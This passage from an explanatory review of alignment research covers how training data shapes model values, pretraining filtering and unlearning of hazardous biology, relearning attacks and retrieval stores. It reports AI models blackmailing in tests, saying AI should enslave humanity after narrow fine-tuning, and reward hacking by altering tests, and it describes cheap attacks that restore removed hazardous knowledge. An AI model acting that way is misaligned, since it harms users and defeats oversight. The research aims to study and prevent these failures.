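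As a remedy, the researchers generated more fiction, in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and principles it wants the model to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misconduct significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar to the tests. Training on a larger set that also included documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the training algorithm makes those that score well more likely.

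Kutasov and colleagues show that a model's expectations about AI affect its conduct, and that new stories can change those expectations. They don't show where the expectations came from, because they did not train a model without the science fiction. A model could also have learned from thrillers about people that a character with a secret and a deadline resorts to blackmail, in which case filtering out stories about AI would not remove the problem.

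It's also unclear what makes a story effective. Tice and colleagues tried fiction too, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than their documents about specific high-stakes situations. Tice and colleagues suspect that novels spend too many words on scenery and plot, or that their small models couldn't apply a novel's lessons to a decision about being shut down. Anthropic used more capable models, and its stories narrated the character's reasoning and feelings. Kutasov and colleagues say they remain uncertain whether stories need those features or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

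### Small amounts of training with broad effects

Fine-tuning provides more dramatic evidence that training text can change values. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect the paper calls emergent misalignment. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, reports that the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, it said that AI should enslave humanity.

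The effect depends on how the training examples present the code. According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, it did not appear when the user in each training example had deliberately asked for insecure code. An assistant that supplies insecure code on request, perhaps for a class on security, is doing what the user wants, while one that gives it to an unsuspecting user is doing harm. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant it was from the harmful examples. A filter that looked only at the code could not distinguish the two kinds of example, because the code is equally insecure in both.

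Text can change a model's character even when it contains no bad conduct for a harmful-text filter to flag. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley's team trained models to give archaic names when asked for a bird species. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which builds on that experiment, reports that GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona after this training. The effect was much weaker in one open model and not significant in another, Qwen3-8B, so it may depend on the model's size or on how its developer trained it.

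Two further results come from Anthropic's work on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model might pass a programming test by altering the test. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this but didn't demonstrate it. Such training could make the models hack more or less. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, but it matters here because claims about Claude's behavior were enough to change the models' behavior, even without examples to imitate.

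A later Anthropic team, led by MacDiarmid, found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard safety training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself. The remedy was again to add text, in this case documents in the style of pretraining text that cut the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behavior. This eliminated the broader misalignment.

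These experiments support the claim that training can change values, but give less support for filtering pretraining data. Most of them used a concentrated set of examples late in training, often written as the assistant's own replies, whereas pretraining data portrays millions of characters, of which a hostile robot is only one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) tested whether misaligned examples in pretraining affect how far bad behavior later spreads, using small models trained on artificial tasks. The researchers varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, trained the models to behave well, and then fine-tuned them on bad behavior in a narrow area. For easy tasks, the pretraining share made little difference to how far the bad behavior spread. For tasks whose outputs were harder to learn, the bad behavior seemed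 to spread only if the models had seen the misaligned version earlier. A filter might therefore limit some kinds of emergent misalignment, though nobody has shown this for a large model trained on ordinary text.

The available evidence from language models is discouraging. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no version of pretraining consistently protected against this. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the good-examples model recommended "absolute censorship" as a policy for a ruler of the world. After fine-tuning on the medical advice, the filtered model produced answers calling for society to enforce gender roles strictly.

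Developers also can't easily tell in advance which text will have such effects. Chen (2026) notes in *Alignment Forecasting* that reading a dataset at face value often doesn't reveal them, and proposes having an AI read the data before training and estimate the probability of each kind of failure. The forecasts were well above chance but not yet reliable enough to use for choosing training data. Even a small amount of bad data may still have a large effect. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can make the poison stronger.

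### The case for training on bad text

Some researchers think that filtering examples of bad conduct out of training data makes a model worse at avoiding it, because a model must recognize an insult to avoid giving one. RogerDearnaley made a similar argument about deception. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a more precise argument about how a model represents toxic language internally.

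A model has more features of a text to represent than it has numbers in each vector, so the directions that stand for them overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a feature *i* is by its largest overlap with any other feature:

E*ᵢ* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |**v***ᵢ* · **v***ⱼ*|

Here **v***ᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. If a developer suppresses an entangled feature, they also partly suppress the features whose directions overlap with it.

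Researchers first tested a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features as vectors of four numbers. At that size, at least one pair of features must overlap, or be entangled, by 0.43 or more, and most features had an entanglement of around 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way in a real model, removing nearly all toxic text leaves the model's representation of toxicity entangled with other features, which makes toxicity hard to suppress without affecting them.

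To find out, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. More 4chan text made the models better at identifying toxic language, and up to 20 percent it also made them more toxic when left alone. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. These are the toxicity scores, out of 100, on prompts from a test called ToxiGen:

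| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering hardly did. With weak steering, it was both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the clean model was with strong steering. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10 percent made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model.

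The advantage is largest with steering and less than two points with ordinary fine-tuning. Toxic training data alone gave no protection against an automated attack that searches for prompts to make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 80 percent of the time against the clean model and 82 percent against the 4chan model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. The models were very small, and offensive language is very different from deceit or ambition, so these results may not generalize.

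In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied how often models with 1.7 billion weights complied with harmful requests. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models on different selections from it. All the models then went through safety training and almost never complied afterwards. Because even harmless further training can undo a model's refusals, the researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

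A model trained on the unselected text complied with 38.8 percent of the requests. A model trained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues then added treated versions of the harmful material to the safe text, one kind at a time:

- Rewriting moderately harmful text to explain its context lowered the rate to 33.6 percent. One rewrite turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
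- Turning the most harmful text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why lowered it to 25.1 percent.
- Adding essays and articles that drew moral lessons from the same material lowered it to 20 percent.

The researchers also put warning tags inside harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure discards continuations that would make the warning tag likely to come next. The method resembles RogerDearnaley's proposal to label bad examples. Adding it lowered the rate to about 8 percent. Tagging had to begin in pretraining to get this result. When the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30 percent.

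Maini and colleagues attribute the poor result from training on safe text alone to the model never having seen unsafe patterns. That may be right, but the selection also removed everything with a score of 1, 2 or 3, including much ordinary history and news, so the model may have done worse because it knew less in general. The five-point difference is also small compared with the improvements that followed. The stronger finding is that treating harmful material helped more than leaving it unchanged or removing it.

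Anthropic's experiments support the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests, and misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, misconduct fell to 3 percent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The good examples in Tice's experiment also often showed an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it. In all these cases, the model read about bad conduct together with a reason to avoid it. A filter that removed every mention of the conduct would have prevented this.

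### Does filtering work for facts but not for conduct?

These results seem to conflict with the success of filters aimed at hazardous biology. *Deep Ignorance* reports that models trained without text on biological threats lacked the knowledge and were slow to acquire it under attack. In the same paper's tests, filtered models from Maini's project did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models, and prompts containing several examples of bad answers got past the filtered models' refusals.

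To reconcile the findings, they propose distinguishing knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests. A propensity doesn't require precise information. A model can insult someone with words it learned from cookbooks and football reports, so removing insults from the training data doesn't stop it from producing them and may make it worse at recognizing them. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so if a developer removes those documents, the model has little else to learn the fact from.

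The researchers present this as speculation, and they did not train matched models to compare the two kinds of filtering. The biology and toxicity experiments used different models, data and attacks, any of which could explain part of the difference.

Rathi and Radford (2026) provide a partial test in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tested whether the models could still learn to refuse medical questions. If a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it, refusal training should have worked poorly on these models.

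The researchers compared three kinds of filtering in models with 1.8 billion weights. The first dropped whole documents. The second, token removal, replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The third, loss masking, let the model see the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. The researchers then trained each model to refuse questions about health and answer ordinary requests, and tested it on new examples of both.

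The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents removed generalized poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that token removal succeeded because the task had become easy. The model only had to distinguish tokens it had trained on from those it had not. Toxicity is different because toxic text mostly uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way. To check this explanation, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but had more trouble telling neurology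 from infectious disease.

This supports the part of the conjecture about facts, since removing knowledge did not have to damage a desirable tendency. But dropping whole documents, the more common way to filter, made refusals worse, which the conjecture doesn't predict. Refusals based on unfamiliarity are also crude. The model can recognize that a question falls in the forbidden area, but it can't easily answer one kind of medical question and refuse another. The biology assistant would need such distinctions once its store contained documents with different levels of restriction, and the permission check would have to make them.

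The claim about propensities is harder to sustain, because Tice and colleagues did change a propensity by filtering. Their filtered model made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one, both before and after post-training. Filtering may affect an AI's conduct more easily than its language because much of what a model learns about how AIs behave comes from text that explicitly discusses AI, which a filter can find. But filtering had a modest effect compared with the good examples, so the evidence fits a weaker claim, that filtering is a poor tool for shaping conduct.

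Training on the bird names changed the model's persona, even though the names are facts. A developer can therefore sort documents into facts and examples of conduct and still be wrong about which of them will affect values.

### Which text to keep out of training

None of these experiments tested whether learning accurate hazardous facts makes a model's values worse. The fine-tuning experiments used examples of an assistant giving harmful medical advice, not correct medical information. The reason to keep details of dangerous pathogens out of the weights is therefore the risk of misuse. Rathi and Radford's results are some evidence that a developer can filter out these details without weakening refusals, if the filter is fine-grained enough.

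The material that developers have the clearest values-based reason to remove shows the assistant itself harming an unsuspecting user, especially if it would be used late in training. Few users need this material, so developers have little reason to put most of it in a retrievable store. When it is useful, as insecure code is for teaching, the developer can rewrite the examples so that the user in them asks for it.

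The evidence favors keeping some toxic and hateful text in training, preferably with explanations or warning labels. The case for removing stories and essays about dangerous AI is weaker than Turner's argument suggested. In one experiment on small models, removing them helped somewhat, but adding good examples helped far more, and filtering then made little further difference. Tice and colleagues make an exception for technical discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it isn't being monitored. These discussions are more like hazardous knowledge than a bad influence, because the danger is in what the model could do with the details.

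On this evidence, the biology assistant's developer would do better to keep stories about deceitful laboratory AIs in the training data and add documents in which a laboratory AI considers hiding a failed experiment but reports it because the scientists will rely on the result.

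## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out of the weights, or taken out later?

The biology assistant's developer can leave stories about AI in the training data, but still has to deal with operational details about pathogens, which are scattered through hundreds of millions of documents. The developer can remove that text before training, or train on everything and then change the finished weights so that the model no longer shows the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. In experiments so far, removing the text first has usually been much harder to undo. An attacker who has the weights and suitable training data can still reverse much of either at low cost.

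### Removing whole documents

The most detailed public account of document filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, for which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They targeted biology, such as how researchers modify viruses, that overlaps with real weapons information, but did not work with the weapons information itself. They used 24,453 scientific papers from the makers of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of such knowledge, as a guide to what to target.

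Their pipeline has two stages:

1. **Keyword list.** Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, read papers from the collection and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Software looks for these terms in every document, and a document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data.
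2. **Classifier.** A small language model, which the researchers trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it is about the target subject. The pipeline removes the document if the probability is above a threshold. A leaflet about covering coughs might contain flagged terms, but the classifier would let it through.

Building and running both stages added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

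The keyword list alone flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, and most of these were harmless. Llama classified only about 11 percent of about 75,000 flagged web documents as on the target subject. But the list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labeled test set.

The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but used both the list and the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more science. It removed 4.96 percent of the documents in this last part, compared with 9.36 percent for the strong filter.

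They then gave the models closed-book tests, in which a model has to answer from its weights alone. A model can score 46 percent on WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and checks which of the four answers has the highest probability under the model. Guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

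| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown (%) | Hazard questions, options hidden (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong (keyword list throughout) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak (classifier added at the end) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but still scored roughly ten points above guessing when the options were shown. That margin may reflect leftover knowledge or just skill at ruling out wrong answers. General knowledge hardly suffered, even though the strong filter had removed a lot of harmless text.

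The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge with a relearning attack, training each model on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a severe test because the exam questions came from the same kind of papers. All the models improved, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training, returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little relearning. Even training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazard questions.

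The computation for an attack of this size costs about $50, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The data may be harder to get. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that collecting truly dangerous text would probably take more expertise. But nobody knows how good an attacker's data has to be. Filtering protects best against people who have neither the papers nor the knowledge to choose them.

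O'Brien's team tried to improve on filtering by filling the gap it left with false biology. They had a model rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and added the results to the last part of training. The attempt failed, and often raised scores on the hazard questions. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect when they filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's accuracy on hazard questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing scores 25 percent. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because the model lost a third of its 8.7-point margin over guessing. O'Brien's weak filter cut accuracy on the full WMDP biology test, including the questions that are easy to game, from 52.8 to 41.2 percent, a loss of 42 percent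 of the margin over guessing. The two effects are closer by this measure than in raw points because Anthropic's unfiltered model had learned so little of the material that a filter could not remove much.

Anthropic's study is more useful as a guide to choosing a filter. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones and used these to compare classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written description of harmful content, performed best but was too expensive to run on all the training data. When they used it only to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model answered hazard questions slightly more accurately than the unfiltered one. Evidently, a classifier that does well on synthetic examples can fail on real web pages. The researchers did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

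### Removing single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop each page whole. One of the web pages that Rathi and Radford used is about a hydroponic farm and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A filter meant to remove medical content must either discard the text about farming too or leave that sentence in the training data. Small fragments like this can add up. An early OpenAI model learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

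Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To label examples for training a classifier, they used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data.

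They then compared loss masking, where the model still reads the medical tokens, with token removal, where it never sees them.

For models with 1.8 billion weights, token removal produced a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text. To calculate this, the researchers measured how well the filtered model predicted medical articles. They then used a series of unfiltered models to estimate how little training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict the articles equally well:

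slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

Loss is the error in predicting text, so a lower loss means better prediction. If training the filtered model took 7,000 hours, an unfiltered model would match it on medicine after about one hour. Dropping whole documents slowed learning only about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because larger models learn more medicine from unfiltered text while filtered models gain much less.

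The number measures how far behind the filtered model is on medicine, not how much work an attacker would need to do. Rathi and Radford also retrained their largest models on medical articles until they could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model could. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that point as models treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method. Those trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and those trained with document filtering needed only one and a half times as many. That last figure is far below the advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things, and a model may learn how medical articles are written well before it can answer questions about their contents.

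Before any attack, the models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. One model's answer to a question about bone cysts was that they "are a type of bacteria". Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did.

Filtering's weakness is mislabeled text. The best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. When the researchers flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They found that a developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text. Larger models can learn the ordinary material from what remains, but every model loses some general ability.

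### Changing a finished model

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, and a developer may discover a hazard only afterward. Unlearning methods start from the finished model and some examples of what it should forget. They also use ordinary text, to check that the rest of the model's knowledge survives. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested three of them:

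- **Gradient difference** reverses normal training on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, while training normally on other text. It minimizes −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where L is the loss on each kind of text and α sets how strongly to protect the rest.
- **RMU** changes the model's internal activity. When the model reads text on the unwanted subject, training disturbs its vectors at chosen layers, pushing them toward a random direction. On other text it keeps them as they were.
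- **Training on wrong answers** teaches the model false versions of each fact, such as the wrong year for an event.

Circuit breaking, which O'Brien's team used for comparison, is similar to RMU. It trains small sets of added weights at several layers. These leave the model's vectors unchanged on harmless text, but on hazardous text they turn each vector until it is perpendicular to the one the original model would have produced. If the original vector was (3, 1), for example, the new one might be (−1, 3), since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Later layers that use information along the old direction then receive none, and the model's answer becomes incoherent. On closed-book tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better when the model was shown the answer options and slightly worse when it wasn't.

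All these methods can make a model fail a test, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger checked for this by making Llama 3 8B unlearn facts unrelated to one another, such as the years of different twentieth-century events. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated treaty, so if the retrained model could date the treaty, the date must still have been in its weights.

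They measured recovery as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-back facts, after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model on the same facts, after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent for every method, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. This held for historical dates, general exam questions and hazard questions from WMDP. The unlearned dates were recovered even when the researchers made RMU so strong that the model lost most of its ability on unrelated questions.

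The most likely explanation is that unlearning mostly teaches a model to avoid producing a certain kind of fact in general. Retraining on some of those facts undoes this, so the model produces the others again too. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was only hidden. A low rate is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because a method could hide each fact in a different way, and recovering one would then not help recover the others.

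Deeb and Roger also found that the choice of test facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is. When they fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, recovery fell below 35 percent for gradient difference and wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts because they can be sure the model learned them nowhere else, but such tests may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

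### Newer attempts to make forgetting last

Later work has made unlearning harder to reverse, but hasn't shown that unlearning removes the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says that NPO, a standard method, leaves the weights at a point where small changes sharply alter the model's behavior, so a little retraining is enough to reverse the unlearning. Many newer methods look for weights where small changes have less effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes one of these methods, acknowledges that researchers still poorly understand why forgotten knowledge returns so easily.

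The best recent scores also come from light tests. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with NPO answered 63 percent of WMDP biology questions correctly after relearning from 60 samples. Adding the paper's own method reduced that to 36 percent. The improvement is large, but the attack was much smaller than the one O'Brien's team ran on their filtered models, which used more than 24,000 papers. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a stronger test can change the result. Some unlearned models seemed robust when the attacker had only unrelated text, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had text on the forgotten subject.

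A more promising approach is to do the forgetting during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20 percent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table compares models with about a billion weights. Relearning effort is the number of tokens of medical articles a model had to train on to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The last column gives the increase in loss on biology questions, compared with no filtering, before any attack.

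| Method | Relearning effort (millions of tokens) | Damage to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Token removal | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 | 0.59 |

Relearning took three times as long after suppression as after filtering alone in the smallest models, and about 20 times as long in the largest. Suppression damaged performance on biology only slightly more than filtering did. RMU, which used the same amount of medical text but only after training, added little to the relearning time. Forgetting therefore seems to last longer if the model never builds on the unwanted knowledge.

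Two million tokens is only a few hundred research papers, and Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past that point. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model kept its lead over the filtered model but ended up level with the token-removal model. Glarou and Jaggi haven't yet tried combining suppression with token removal.

### Larger models and narrower subjects

All these language models are tiny by current standards, and filtering might work better or worse on larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of size in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a bigger effect on larger models, and performance on other proteins barely changed. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost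 performance at every size, for at most about $80 of computing time.

The two studies found opposite trends in how resistance changes with model size. Larger language models in Rathi and Radford's study needed a smaller share of their original training data to relearn the subject, while larger protein models needed a larger share. A developer can't infer much from either trend about a model hundreds of times bigger. Rathi and Radford worry that a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with how to extend filtering to other languages. O'Brien's training data was in English, and a list of English terms would miss a protocol in Russian.

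Choosing medicine as the subject may also make filtering look easier than it is. Medicine is a broad field with its own vocabulary, and thousands of journals label their articles as medical. The developer of a biology assistant wants to remove details from a small part of virology, and these are written in the same words as vaccine research. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share concepts and causal structure as well as vocabulary, so neither keywords nor broad cuts can separate them. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they made their filter more aggressive, as ordinary chemistry and biology suffered first.

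*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data with a marker in front of them, and teaching the model to refuse questions about their content. The model kept 93 percent of its score on a general exam and did poorly on hazard questions. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so this method lacks the protection against theft that keeping hazardous knowledge in retrievable context is meant to provide.

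Even if a filter removed every dangerous sentence, a model might still work out the missing information from harmless papers, much as GPT-3.5 worked out the hidden city. None of the filtering experiments tested for this directly. O'Brien's filters would have made it harder because they removed so much of the surrounding biology. A more precise filter would keep more of that biology but also leave more clues.

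### What is left for a store to supply

The method a developer chooses determines what knowledge the assistant lacks, and so what the store has to contain. After document filtering, the assistant lacks everything on the removed pages, including the harmless parts. With a keyword list as broad as O'Brien's, most of those pages would be ordinary science and could go into an open part of the store. Only the small hazardous share would stay behind the permission check. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a restricted database like this for trusted users, because its filtered models could still use hazardous information in a passage they were given.

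Token removal leaves a narrower gap in the model's knowledge, but one that may be harder to fill. The model learns from the text around the removed words but never learns to use the words themselves. When a question contained medical terms, Rathi and Radford's models repeated the terms in their answers and almost always used them wrongly. The vaccine laboratory might need to give its assistant definitions and background along with the protocol, or use a model trained with loss masking, which has at least seen the terms in context.

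Unlearning is the method least suited to use with a store. Most of the knowledge stays in the weights, where a thief could recover it, so restricting access to the store would protect only a second copy. Circuit breaking also makes it harder for the model to use a retrieved passage on the subject, even when the scientist asking has permission to read it. Suppression during pretraining might have the same side effect, since it too trains the model to do badly on such text, but Glarou and Jaggi tested their models only without a passage.

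## Can a model work from a store of facts it has not memorised?

When the vaccine laboratory opens the restricted part of the store, its assistant has to work with facts it never learned. Several teams have built models that do this, but to avoid copyright claims or make small models more accurate, not to withhold dangerous information. Their models use stored facts about people, places and dates well. It is less clear how much of this knowledge the weights still hold, and the experiments provide very little evidence about procedures.

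### Training on permitted text and storing the rest

Developers train models on a great deal of copyrighted text, which is hard to remove from the weights if an owner objects. For *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained models with 1.3 billion weights only on legally safe text, such as court opinions, old books and openly licensed code. They put riskier text, including news, recent books and clinical notes, into stores that the models searched at run time. Nearly 60 percent of the main model's training text was code and 27 percent was legal writing, so without a store it predicted most other kinds of text poorly.

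They tried two ways of using a store. One was to find the passage most similar to the text so far and put it in the context. The other never puts stored text in the context at all. For every token in the store, the software saves a vector that the model computes from the preceding text, along with the token itself. When the model is about to write a word, the software finds the saved vectors closest to the current one and looks at which tokens came next. Closer matches count for more. It then mixes the resulting probabilities with the model's own:

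P(next token) = λ · P(model) + (1 − λ) · P(store)

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. One of the test passages, from a Harry Potter novel, breaks off after "there had been a mass breakout from". The store contains an earlier novel in which a character was ordered "to be sent to Azkaban", the wizards' prison. Suppose the model alone gives "Azkaban" a probability of 1 percent, the store gives it 90 percent, and λ is 0.7. The mixture gives it 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 90, or about 28 percent.

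The researchers compared the results with those of Pythia, a model of about the same size trained on a broad mix of mostly riskier text. They used perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

| Text to predict | SILO, no store | SILO, passage in context | SILO, store mixed into predictions | Pythia, no store |
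|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Recent books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Mixing in the store closed 91 percent of the average gap between the two models, but only 28 percent of the gap on books. The average also makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers built a separate store for each test from the same kind of text, and Pythia also improved when they gave it a store.

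Putting a passage in the context, as the biology assistant would, closed only 27 percent of the gap. To find out why, the researchers replaced parts of the model with Pythia. Using Pythia to find similar text made little difference, but using it to make the predictions helped a lot. A model can evidently search for text on an unfamiliar subject better than it can read it. However, these were small models from 2023 that got a single passage chosen by matching words, and current models read supplied text far better.

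Removing text from the store took away most of its benefit to the model, as intended. The researchers tested the model on each Harry Potter book in turn. With the other six books in the store, average perplexity was 12.9. Without them, it rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 that the model scored with no store.

That result depends on the model not having trained on the books. With ordinary retrieval, a developer adds a store to a model that may already have learned much of what is in it. Deleting a document from the store doesn't remove what the model has learned, and when a search fails the model can answer from memory. Good scores with ordinary retrieval are also weak evidence that a model could do without that memory. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models either a store of web text they had never seen or a store of text from their own training data. The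 familiar text produced 72 to 92 percent of the improvement that the new text did, so most of the benefit came from having the right passage available, whether or not the model had trained on it.

### A model that looks facts up

SILO's developers sorted whole collections of text into safe and risky. A group at Cornell University instead separated facts from the sentences that contain them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of passages, then used these to train a smaller model that marked the facts in a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes:

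Napoleon was born on (Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

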